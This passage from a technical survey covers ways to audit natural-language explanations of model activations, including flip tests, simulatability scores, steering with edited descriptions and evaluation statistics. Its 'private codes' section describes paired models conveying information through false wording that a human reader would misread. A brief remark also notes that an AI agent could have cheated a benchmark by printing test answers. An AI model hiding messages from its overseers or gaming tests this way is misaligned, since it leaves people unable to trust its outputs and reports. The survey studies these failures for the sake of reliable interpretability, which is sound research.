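Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, used this approach to audit the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. If *z* is a description and *r* is its reconstruction score, the effect of flipping claim *c* is

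Δ*r*(*c*) = *r*(*z*) − *r*(*z* with *c* replaced by a false alternative).

The score is 0 when the reconstruction is no closer to the right activation than to an unrelated one, and 1 when it is perfect. It measures whether the reconstructor would have produced a different activation if the words had been different. Dingeto calls this effect "grounding", but we call it *reconstruction dependence* and reserve "grounding" for whether the verbalizer would have written different words if the activation had been different.

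The descriptions scored 0.84 on average. Replacing a specific claim with a false one lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of the 1,517 claims. The figure was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10.

Dingeto calls the 2% a lower bound because the method misses claims that do reflect the activation. In a related control, a reconstruction test recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Repetition may also cause the method to miss claims. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit in every paragraph, so changing one mention would leave many others for the reconstructor to use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed every mention when they used an edited description to steer the model towards a different rhyme. That experiment belongs with the prediction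 tests in the next section.

Dingeto also altered whole descriptions to find out what the score did depend on.

| Change to the description | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Function words, such as "the", masked | 0.72 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

The reconstructor apparently relies on the overall meaning, which many words convey together. The specific facts may not even have been available in the activation. After correcting for chance, a linear probe on a single activation recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy and the gist with 18%. The verbalizer's training examples were full of names and quotations, so it may supply them whether or not it can read them from the activation.

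Flip tests are easy to get wrong. One model that Dingeto tried as an editor changed only the intended claim in 68% of cases. In most of the rest, it also rewrote surrounding text, which inflated the apparent dependence about sevenfold. The model Dingeto used for the final results made valid edits 99% of the time. Control activations also need to be chosen carefully. Dingeto first tested the probe on activations from the next row of the dataset and expected chance performance, but the probe got 16% because adjacent rows often came from the same document and contained the same facts.

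### Private codes

A claim can also be false and still matter to the reconstruction. Dingeto studied this with small models trained on stories from a template, which made every claim checkable. Each story gives a character's name, a place and an object, then an activity and something the character finds. Dingeto read the activation after the object but before the activity. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The autoencoder's description scored 0.94, although only one of its five claims was true.

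| Claim in the description | Truth | Drop in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The character is Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| She is at the market | Forest | 0.10 |
| She carries a mirror | Compass | 0.11 |
| She goes on to paint | Juggle | 0.14 |
| She finds a shell | Bead | 0.00 |

The reconstructor relied on "market", "mirror" and "paint", which were all wrong. The activity had not yet come up when Dingeto read the activation. Because the two models learn together, they can settle on any word as a signal, as two card players might agree that a cough means a good hand. Dingeto calls false wording a *private code* when only the paired reconstructor can use it. Private codes appeared in all five runs of the standard training method.

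To detect these codes, Dingeto gave the same descriptions to an independent reconstructor, trained without seeing the audited pair's output. For the kinds of claim that carried codes, flipping a claim had affected the score in 53% to 89% of cases with the original reconstructor, compared with 8% to 23% with the independent one. True claims kept their effect, which they should also have lost if the new reconstructor had simply been worse.

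Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can rule out such codes. Let *V* be the verbalizer, *R* the reconstructor and σ any reversible recoding of descriptions, such as one that swaps "forest" and "market" everywhere. Apply σ to everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor undo it before reading. The round trip is then

(*R* ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ *V*) = *R* ∘ *V*.

Recoding the descriptions changes none of the reconstructions, and therefore none of the scores, but a person reading the descriptions would now read that forests are markets.

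The proof shows that codes are possible, not that released systems use them. Denamganaï looked for codes by swapping reconstructors between the Qwen and Gemma autoencoders. Gemma's descriptions were somewhat easier to use with Gemma's own reconstructor, which suggests some private conventions, but Qwen's descriptions were not easier to use with Qwen's own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French reduced accuracy only slightly. That is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but weaker evidence against codes like Mia's, because a description that mentions a market still mentions one after it is translated.

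A private code may even be artifact-grounded. A verbalizer could write "mirror" whenever the object in the story is a compass, and a different word for every other object. Its claim would then depend on exactly the right part of the activation and still be false. An evaluator can't detect this by flipping words in the description, and would have to change the object in the story and see whether the word changes.

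### Changing how the systems are trained

Lek and colleagues argue that the standard reward gives no credit for some useful information. If an activation could point north, east, south or west, the description "east or west" eliminates half the possibilities. But the average of east and west is the centre, the same as the average of all four, so the best single guess doesn't improve and the verbalizer gets no reward.

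The alternative, *Flow-NLA*, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy points roughly northeast, the description "east or west" is enough for the reconstructor to choose east. The table shows the share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.

| Target model | Standard method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
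|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81% | 73% |

The descriptions also had fewer writing defects and were about as useful for answering questions. Most of the benefit came from preventing the increase in false claims that standard training causes, and well over half the claims still failed the check. Flow-NLA gives the verbalizer credit for more kinds of information, but it doesn't reward truth either.

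Another approach is to reward true claims directly, for example by checking whether the names and numbers in a description appear in the source text. In an informal trial on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, this more than tripled the share of names and numbers that appeared in the source, without hurting reconstruction. It also rewards the verbalizer for copying from the text, which is the text inversion problem from the section on withholding the artifact. Lek and colleagues decided against supervision from the source text because it would bias descriptions away from information that only the activation contains.

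Rewarding reconstruction dependence worked less well. Dingeto tried it in two ways, and the rewarded measure improved, but a separate audit of individual claims showed no gain. The verbalizer had learned to merge and repackage sentences, which changed what the measure counted. Choosing the most truthful of five descriptions lowered the share of false claims only slightly, from 75% to 69%.

Dingeto's preferred remedy, RECAP, changes the target model. During the target's training, simple auxiliary predictors predict chosen facts from its activations, and their errors are added to the target's loss. The target therefore learns to keep those facts in an easily readable form. For the story about Mia, an autoencoder built on such a target correctly reported the forest and the compass, and flipping either claim lowered the score by more than 0.3. No private codes appeared in any of the five main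 runs. The description also correctly said that Mia would juggle, but flipping that claim had no effect on the score. It was a lucky guess, because the activation could not have contained that fact.

The gains were smaller on Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model. With 64 chosen words, about 45% of the words the verbalizer reported were in the text, compared with 6% without RECAP. More usefully, a probe could now check the verbalizer's claims about the chosen words, separating true from false with an AUC of 0.96, up from 0.82. When Dingeto replaced true words with false ones picked to keep the reconstruction score high, the probe still detected them with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model fell to chance.

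RECAP protects only facts chosen in advance, and most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors. It also can't help an evaluator explain a model that someone else has already trained.

### Claims that the source text cannot settle

Checking claims against the source text shows whether they are true of the text. But the descriptions are supposed to be about the model's activation, which can contain information that the text does not.

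Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one conversation it switched to Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions had mentioned Russian well before the switch, even before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. A judge comparing those descriptions with the text would have marked "Russian" as unsupported, but the model did answer in Russian, even when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They later found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. In five such conversations, the descriptions repeatedly named the language the model was about to use and almost never named others.

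*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a more controlled test, in which activations for single words were added and subtracted, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and autoencoders described the result. The descriptions named the word that completes the analogy ("queen" in this example) 80% to 87% of the time, although it was in none of the three inputs. When the descriptions mentioned neither of the added words, they named it even more often, 91% to 95% of the time, so the verbalizer was probably not just producing it by association with those words. The vectors are artificial, but the results show that a word missing from the input can correctly describe an activation.

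A claim that contradicts the text could also be a correct reading of the activations, if the target model misunderstood the text. The figure of over 75% is therefore the share of claims that fail a comparison with the text, which may differ from the share that are false about the activations. Lek and colleagues' judge left out claims about hidden computation and predictions of upcoming text, since they can't be checked against the text.

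Not every failed claim deserves the benefit of this doubt. For example, nobody has suggested that Qwen internally represented Jonn Hart's name as Kristopher Ellis. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves say that false claims about the text are a reason to worry about claims that can't be checked. It is unclear how much to worry, because the two kinds of claim could have different error rates. Explanations may get names and quotations wrong mainly because a single activation doesn't store them, and that reason wouldn't apply to a claim about which language the model is about to use. Measuring the error rate for claims about internal states requires cases where the evaluator already knows the state, such as the models with planted secrets in the previous section.

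### A procedure for auditing claims

1. **Split the explanation into claims.** Each should be a single statement that could be true or false by itself. Group repeated statements of the same claim, so that they can be flipped together.
2. **Classify each claim by specificity and subject.** Separate themes, named entities and details, since their error rates differ so much. Also separate claims about the input from claims about the model's beliefs, plans or next words.
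3. **Check the claims about the input.** Mark each as supported, contradicted or unsupported, and quote the passage that decides it. Leave claims about internal states unmarked at this stage.
4. **Flip each claim.** Replace it everywhere with a false alternative of the same kind, such as another king of the same dynasty, and confirm that nothing else changed. Measure the drop in the reconstruction score, and compare it with the drops from harmless rewording.
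5. **Swap the evaluator.** Repeat the flips with a reconstructor that never trained on this verbalizer's output.

The results suggest different readings, although none is certain for a single claim.

| Comparison with the text | Score drops with the paired reconstructor | Score drops with an independent one | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Yes | Yes | The claim conveys a fact from the activation |
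| Supported | No | No | A lucky guess, or a fact the flip test missed |
| Contradicted | Yes | No | A private code |
| Contradicted | Yes | Yes | A wrong detail that conveys something related, or the target's own mistake |
| Unsupported or not checkable | Yes | Yes | Possibly a real internal state, worth testing on an altered target |
| Contradicted or unsupported | No | No | Probably confabulated |

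Steps 4 and 5 need a reconstructor, which activation oracles and code explainers don't have. An evaluator can instead test their claims by editing the program or the target model, as in the previous two sections.

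## Testing explanations by what they predict

Any explanation, from a code summary to a verbalizer's description, should help someone predict what the artifact will do. To test this, an evaluator gives the explanation to a *reader*, a person or AI model who can't see the artifact. The reader predicts the artifact's behaviour on new inputs, and the evaluator runs the artifact to check.

Researchers call this a test of *simulatability*. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In *forward simulation*, the reader gets an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the reader gets an input, its output and an explanation, and predicts the output for a changed input. Neither form needs an expert to write the correct answers, because the predictions can be checked against the artifact's actual outputs.

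### Scoring descriptions of neurons

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) reports an early large-scale version of this test. A neuron is a small unit of a network whose activity on each token is a single number. GPT-4 wrote a short label for each neuron in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 Small. GPT-4 then used only the label to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of some texts. The label's score was the correlation between predicted and real activity. According to OpenAI's summary, the researchers labelled 307,200 neurons. Most labels scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

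In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) retested 300 of these high scorers. For each label, they wrote sentences containing things it covered and collected sentences that activated the neuron. The neurons responded to only 64% of what their labels covered, and only 50% of what activated the neurons fit their labels. For example, one neuron labelled "days of the week" stayed inactive on a sentence about Thursday.

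The original scores missed these errors because each was computed from ten excerpts, five on which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts exposes the mistake is about 0.5%.

When Huang and colleagues paired labels with randomly chosen neurons, the match fell to zero, so the labels did contain real information about their neurons. But the first test had used inputs on which a roughly right label and an exactly right one lead to the same predictions.

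### Readers who don't need the explanation

Readers often have good expectations about a whole model's answers before they see any explanation, which is not true of a single neuron's behaviour. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the answers of small text classifiers, such as one that sorts biographies by profession. The classifier got half the test texts wrong, so a language model that always gave the true answer would score 0.5. On several datasets, language models given no explanation and no examples of the classifier's behaviour scored above 0.7. Even if they matched all of the classifier's correct answers, they must also have matched at least 40% of its errors. Presumably some texts lead both models to the same wrong answer.

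Good and bad explanations can get the same score. For a classifier choosing between dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against "dentist". Readers' average score was 0.712 with either method.

The obvious remedy, hiding the class names so that the reader has to predict "Class 1" or "Class 2", lets an explanation score well just by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues showed this with a dummy explanation that revealed only which profession each number stood for. It beat every real method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

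### Adjusting for guesses and leaks

The simplest correction is to subtract the score of a reader who has no explanation. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) added a correction for explanations that give away the answer. If a model explains its choice of "exhaustion" by writing that runners get exhausted, the reader can copy the answer without learning anything about how the model chose it.

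They count an explanation as *leaking* if the reader can predict the output from the explanation alone, without the input. They then compute the gain over a reader with only the input, separately for leaking and nonleaking explanations, and average the two gains with equal weight:

LAS = ½ (gain on leaking cases + gain on nonleaking cases).

Here is an invented example with 100 cases.

| | Cases | Right from the input alone | Right with the explanation too | Gain |
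|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 56 (70%) | 80 (100%) | +30 points |
| Nonleaking | 20 | 14 (70%) | 10 (50%) | −20 points |
| All | 100 | 70 (70%) | 90 (90%) | +20 points |

Explanations that didn't give away the answer misled the reader, so the adjusted score is only (30 − 20) / 2 = 5 points, even though the raw accuracy of 90% and the gain of 20 points look excellent.

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On a set of common-sense questions, one method's explanations let the reader predict 92.3% of the model's answers, compared with 90.1% for human answers and explanations. After the adjustment, the method's explanations scored −1.3 points and the human explanations scored 14.7.

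Equal weighting has a drawback when nearly all explanations leak. Hase and colleagues estimate that 97% of human explanations leak on their other dataset, so half of the adjusted score rests on the remaining 3%. Their automated reader also missed leaks. The researchers could predict the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations it classed as nonleaking.

Counterfactual simulation reduces leakage, since the answer to the original question may be wrong for the changed one. Some leakage remains because many changes don't affect the answer, so a reader can do well by repeating the original answer.

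In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) largely avoided the problem of guessing by using formulas with arbitrary numbers. Their reader gets the printed description of a statistical model, such as y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01, and has to calculate a prediction using coefficients that can't be known from general knowledge. But they also used an AI agent to design models whose descriptions would score well, and the agent could have cheated by printing the test answers. They told it not to, and hid 157 of their 200 tests from the design process as a check.

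### CHIVE and the effects of editing a prompt

*Would this change your answer?* applies these ideas to behaviour that nobody planted. Its pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for surprising behaviour in a target model's replies to real users. An AI investigator then edits the prompt and samples 30 new replies to each version. This produces questions with measured answers, such as whether renaming the parameters would stop the mistake about the rain effect described earlier. An edit counts as having an effect if it changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change is at most 15. The researchers discard results in between.

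The reader sees the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit matters. Some readers can also call, up to five times, a tool that reads the target's activations. The table gives AUCs on 1,294 questions about Gemma-3-27B.

| Reader's tool | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (conversation only) | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
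| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any reader, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. More tool calls, different prompts and a second target model didn't change the result. Bias against the tools is unlikely to explain it, since all four researchers had also worked on activation oracles.

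The tools changed 8% to 16% of Claude's yes-or-no verdicts, so the readers weren't ignoring them. The problem was that the tools described the edited feature and the behaviour but rarely connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only three of 479 edits that had an effect.

In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Claude wrongly concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without the descriptions, Claude had noticed that "xqc" appeared nowhere else in the prompt and leaned towards the right answer.

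Despite the null result, the descriptions could still have come from the activations, because a description can be read entirely from an activation and still repeat what the conversation already shows. Nobody knows how many of these effects even a perfect reader of activations could predict without running the experiment. The test also covers only behaviour whose causes can be isolated by editing the prompt, but people most want such tools for behaviour where that isn't possible.

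*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) got a better result for a different kind of explanation, in which models explain their own answers. For every model tested, the explanations helped a second model predict the first model's answers to related questions. The paper also concludes that models have information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. CHIVE looked for such an advantage by training both models in a pair on identical data about one of them, and found none. It tested yes-or-no predictions rather than written explanations, so both results could be right.

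### Choosing inputs on which prior knowledge fails

Subtracting the score readers get without an explanation accounts for the reader's prior knowledge but not the explainer's, which is the knowledge in question here. A reader who has never heard of binary search will predict the code's behavior much better after reading a textbook account of the algorithm, even if the explainer never read the code.

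A fairer comparison uses a second explanation written by the same explainer without the artifact. Suppose a reader predicts a function's outputs correctly 60% of the time with no explanation, 85% with one based on the function's name alone, and 88% with one based on the code. The last explanation raises accuracy by 28 percentage points, but only 3 of those points depend on the explainer having had the code.

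The inputs in that example may be too easy to reveal more. The edited `binary_search` has a reversed comparison, which makes it work on descending lists. The table shows what it returns for the list [1, 3, 5, 7, 9].

| Value searched for | Prediction from the textbook account | What the edited function returns |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | −1 (not found) | −1 |
| 7 | 3 | −1 |

A reader who knows only the textbook account gets the first two right, so success on them doesn't show where the explanation came from. The third is a *discriminating input*, one on which prior knowledge and the artifact give different answers. If the explanation leads the reader to predict −1 there, it must contain something the textbook account lacks. If it leads to correct predictions on many such inputs, it most likely came from the code.

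An evaluator can find discriminating inputs by running the original and edited programs on the same inputs and keeping those where the outputs differ. For a model with no earlier version to compare, Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases that the model gets wrong. On those cases, a reader who predicts the model's output by solving the task will often be wrong.

The test set still needs ordinary inputs. If every question has a surprising answer, a reader can succeed by rejecting the obvious one, especially when there are only two options. Ordinary inputs also reveal when an explanation is right about the edit but wrong about everything else.

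Even a good score on discriminating inputs rules out only the guesses from prior knowledge that the evaluator thought of. A search for descending lists is a common programming exercise, so an explainer could in principle have guessed it from a comment or a variable name. Arbitrary edits, such as making a function return the third match instead of the first, are harder to guess.

### Swapping components that supposedly do the same job

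Prediction tests can also change a target model's internals. If a label correctly describes what a neuron contributes, altering the neuron should alter the behaviour that depends on it. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced a neuron's activity with its activity on a different input. They found little or no sign that the labelled neurons controlled the answers. A neuron can respond reliably to years even if the model doesn't use that neuron to calculate with years.

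Haklay and colleagues used an intervention to judge explanations without comparing them to published ones. Their agent and one-pass labeller had grouped attention heads by function. If two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should barely affect the model.

Each head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to (KQ) and another that determines what information it passes on (OV). For every pair of heads, the researchers swapped each set separately and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed, using 40 example texts. The distance between two heads is the average of the two changes:

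dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. It is zero if the swap changes nothing.

They then scored each grouping by its average *silhouette*. A head's silhouette is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is its average distance to the rest of its own group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group. The silhouette approaches 1 when groups are tight and well separated, and is negative when the head is closer to another group than to its own.

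| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average | One-pass labeller, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both AI systems beat random grouping in every case but usually scored below the experts. Results varied a lot between runs, and each system's best grouping for acronyms scored 0.30, compared with the experts' 0.16. Haklay and colleagues suggest using the measure to choose among runs. They call the measure a proof of concept and acknowledge that it doesn't solve all the problems they found with comparing explanations to published ones.

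The measure can't detect recall. Claude could recite most of the indirect-object circuit, and a perfectly recited grouping would get the same 0.21 as the experts' grouping. The measure also doesn't assess wording, so a system could group the right heads together and describe their shared function wrongly without lowering its score.

An evaluator could test for recall by altering a model so that prior knowledge about it gives the wrong answer. A layer adds the outputs of its heads together, so swapping all the weights of two heads in the same layer leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. In GPT-2 Small, head 9 of layer 9 is a name mover. If the evaluator swaps all its weights with those of head 2 in that layer, head 2 becomes the name mover, and an explainer that still assigns the role to head 9 is reciting prior knowledge.

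### Steering a model with an edited explanation

Natural language autoencoders allow more direct intervention because their reconstructor turns text back into activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbalizer's description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

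The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference, Δ, between the resulting activations. Then they added it to the real activation *h* at the line break:

*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the push. When the push was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were garbled. Replacing the activation outright with the one reconstructed from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it did work on the older Haiku 3.5 with an autoencoder trained at a different layer.

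A push towards "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write that word, whatever it had planned. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalized. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a push in a random direction. The edit changed only "reward" to "penalty", so it couldn't have worked by making Claude more likely to write an added word. The setup is fragile, and the researchers note that the original behaviour doesn't seem to reproduce through Claude's public interface.

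These experiments show that the reconstructor can translate a change in wording into a change in behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the verbalizer read the plan from the activation, because the reconstructor accepts any text, including a guess. The plan was also easy to guess. CHIVE described the rhyming behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. Opus 4.1 listed planning ahead among its first three in 8 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in all 10. Both models predate the autoencoder paper, but an earlier study had reported the same planning in Haiku 3.5, so the models may have been recalling that finding.

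To separate these possibilities, an evaluator could show a language model only the first line and have it describe what Claude is planning. If the same edits to that description steer Claude equally well, the successful steering is no evidence that the verbalizer read the plan from the activation.

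## A complete evaluation with numbers

The counts in this evaluation are invented. An evaluator wants to know whether a code explainer reads programs or relies on prior knowledge. The evaluator picks 200 familiar programs and writes one question about each program's behaviour, such as what order `binary_search` needs its list in. The textbook answer is "ascending". The evaluator then makes one edit to each program that changes the right answer, here to "descending", and runs both versions to confirm the change. The evaluator also uses 200 unfamiliar programs that are about as difficult as the altered ones.

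| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Original programs, with the code | 188 of 200 right |
| Original programs, code withheld | Textbook answer 170 times, another answer 30 times |
| Altered programs, with the code | Altered program's answer 124 times, textbook answer 56 times, another answer 20 times |
| Unfamiliar programs, with the code | 150 of 200 right |

### Four measures

| Measure | Calculation | Result | 95% interval |
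|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over baseline | 188/200 − 170/200 | 9 points | 4 to 14 |
| Artifact-following rate | 124/200 | 62% | 55% to 69% |
| Prior-answer rate | 56/200 | 28% | 22% to 34% |
| Familiarity effect | 150/200 − 124/200 | 13 points | 4 to 22 |

The *gain over baseline* is small because the explainer could answer 85% of the questions without the code, which left at most 15 points to gain. The altered programs leave more room because, without the code, the explainer can't tell which version it is being asked about. It would give the textbook answer to the same 170 questions and get them all wrong, so it could get at most 30 of 200 right (15%). With the code it gets 62%, so the code adds at least 47 points on the altered programs, compared with 9 on the originals.

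The *artifact-following rate* is the share of altered programs for which the explainer gives the new correct answer, and the *prior-answer rate* is the share for which it gives the old one. The two rates add up to 90% because the other 10% of answers match neither version. An evaluator who recorded only "right" and "wrong" couldn't distinguish an explainer that recites the old answer from one that makes some other error.

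The explainer misses 38% of the altered programs, but prior knowledge may not cause all of these errors. It also misses 25% of the unfamiliar programs, for which it has no textbook answer. If the two sets are equally difficult, difficulty accounts for 25 of the 38 percentage points and familiarity for the other 13.

The *familiarity effect* is less than half the prior-answer rate. Thirteen points is 26 programs, but the explainer gave the textbook answer for 56. For many of the other 30, it may have been unable to follow the code anyway, and given the textbook answer instead of a random wrong one. Familiarity can also help, since someone who recognizes a binary search knows where to look for the comparison, so the 13 points are the harm minus the help.

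This estimate depends on how closely the two sets of programs match in difficulty. If the unfamiliar programs were 5 points easier than the altered ones, the familiarity effect would be 8 points. Testing the same altered programs with neutral names, as described in the section on changing a program, avoids the need to match two sets.

### Where the intervals come from

The usual standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* items is

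SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For 124 out of 200, the standard error is 3.4 points, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For a difference between two separate sets of programs, the standard error is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). The familiarity effect combines standard errors of 3.1 and 3.4 points, so its own standard error is 4.6 points.

These formulas are unreliable for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which nominal 95% intervals based on 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software provides. If an explainer gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For 124 out of 200, the Wilson interval is 55% to 68%, close to the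 formula's, so the choice hardly matters here.

An interval also depends on what the evaluator wants to generalize to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a particular set of questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The intervals above are for the larger population. They are valid only if the 200 programs are a fair sample of it, which they won't be if the evaluator chose programs that were easy to edit.

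### The paired test

The explainer answered the same 200 questions with and without the code, so the evaluator can compare its answers program by program.

| | Right without the code | Wrong without the code |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the code** | 164 | 24 |
| **Wrong with the code** | 6 | 6 |

Only the 30 programs on which the two runs differ can show whether the code helped. If it made no difference, those programs should split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far the split of 24 to 6 is from even:

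(24 − 6)² / (24 + 6) = 10.8.

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 1,000 evaluations. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, prefer this version of the test and a variant called mid-*p* to the traditional exact test, which is too cautious. All three lead to the same conclusion here.

The totals of 188 and 170 aren't enough to run the test, because they fit any split from 18–0 to 30–12. Readers can't check the result if a report gives only the totals.

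Li and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare verbalizers with a model that saw only the text. They applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test when a study runs several. With Llama 3, the verbalizer trained on LatentQA data was significantly better than the text-only model on two of the six tasks and significantly worse on one, with no significant difference on the other three.

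### Repeated runs of the same program

Suppose the evaluator asks about each altered program five times and gets 620 right answers out of 1,000. Treating these as 1,000 independent results gives an interval of 59% to 65%. But if the explainer always gives the same answer for a given program, the repeated runs add no information, and the interval should still be 55% to 69%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of variation. If *V* is the variation between questions, *W* is the average variation between repeated answers to one question, and the model answers each of *n* questions *K* times, the variance of the average score is

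(*V* + *W*/*K*) / *n*.

Adding runs reduces only the second term, while adding programs reduces both. The simplest correct method is to average the runs for each program, then calculate the standard error from the 200 averages.

Several edits to one program are related in the same way, as are several questions about one passage. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Haklay and colleagues averaged fifteen groupings of components for each circuit, but these came from three analyses, each grouped five times, so they provide less information than fifteen independent results.

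### When the judge makes mistakes

The counts so far assume perfect grading. That is realistic for one-word answers, which a short program can check, but evaluators usually give longer explanations to a judge model. A judge's *sensitivity*, *q*₁, is the share of right answers it accepts, and its *specificity*, *q*₀, is the share of wrong answers it rejects. If the true rate is θ, the judge will report

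*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate *q*₁ and *q*₀ from a sample that people have also graded, then solve for the true rate:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

In their example, a judge that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones overstates the share of right answers when the true share is below 75% and understates it when the true share is above 75%.

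*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) provides real error rates. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, and it recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If a judge of explanations had the same error rates, a reported 62% would mean a true rate of about 70%. The interval would run from about 60% to a little over 80%, because the error rates are uncertain.

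Applying the same correction to the 94% score on the original programs gives an impossible 108%. A judge that accepts only 87% of right answers would be very unlikely to accept 94% of all answers, so error rates measured on one task can't simply be reused on another.

They may not even carry over from the original programs to the altered ones, because a judge that has also learned the textbook account may accept it when it is wrong. Suppose the judge marks 10 of the 56 textbook answers on altered programs as right. The artifact-following rate rises from 62% to 67%, and the prior-answer rate falls from 28% to 23%. The familiarity effect shrinks to 8 points, with an interval from −1 to 17, so the evaluator can no longer conclude that familiarity did harm.

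In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measures a judge's quality as *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when grading one model's answers but only 0.09 when grading another's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. An evaluator of explanations should therefore have people grade a random sample from each condition, including many textbook answers to altered programs.

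### Memory against context

An altered program is a special case of a document in the prompt that contradicts what a language model learned in training. Researchers have studied for years how models respond to such documents. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked six models 1,294 questions and supplied documents in which they had sometimes changed the answer. They sorted the responses into the same three groups used here: the model's prior answer, the document's answer and neither.

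| Which source was right | Used prior answer | Used document | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the document (six models) | 4% to 7% | 79% to 90% | 6% to 17% |
| Only the prior answer (six models) | 21% to 59% | 31% to 63% | 7% to 26% |
| Only the code (invented example) | 28% | 62% | 10% |

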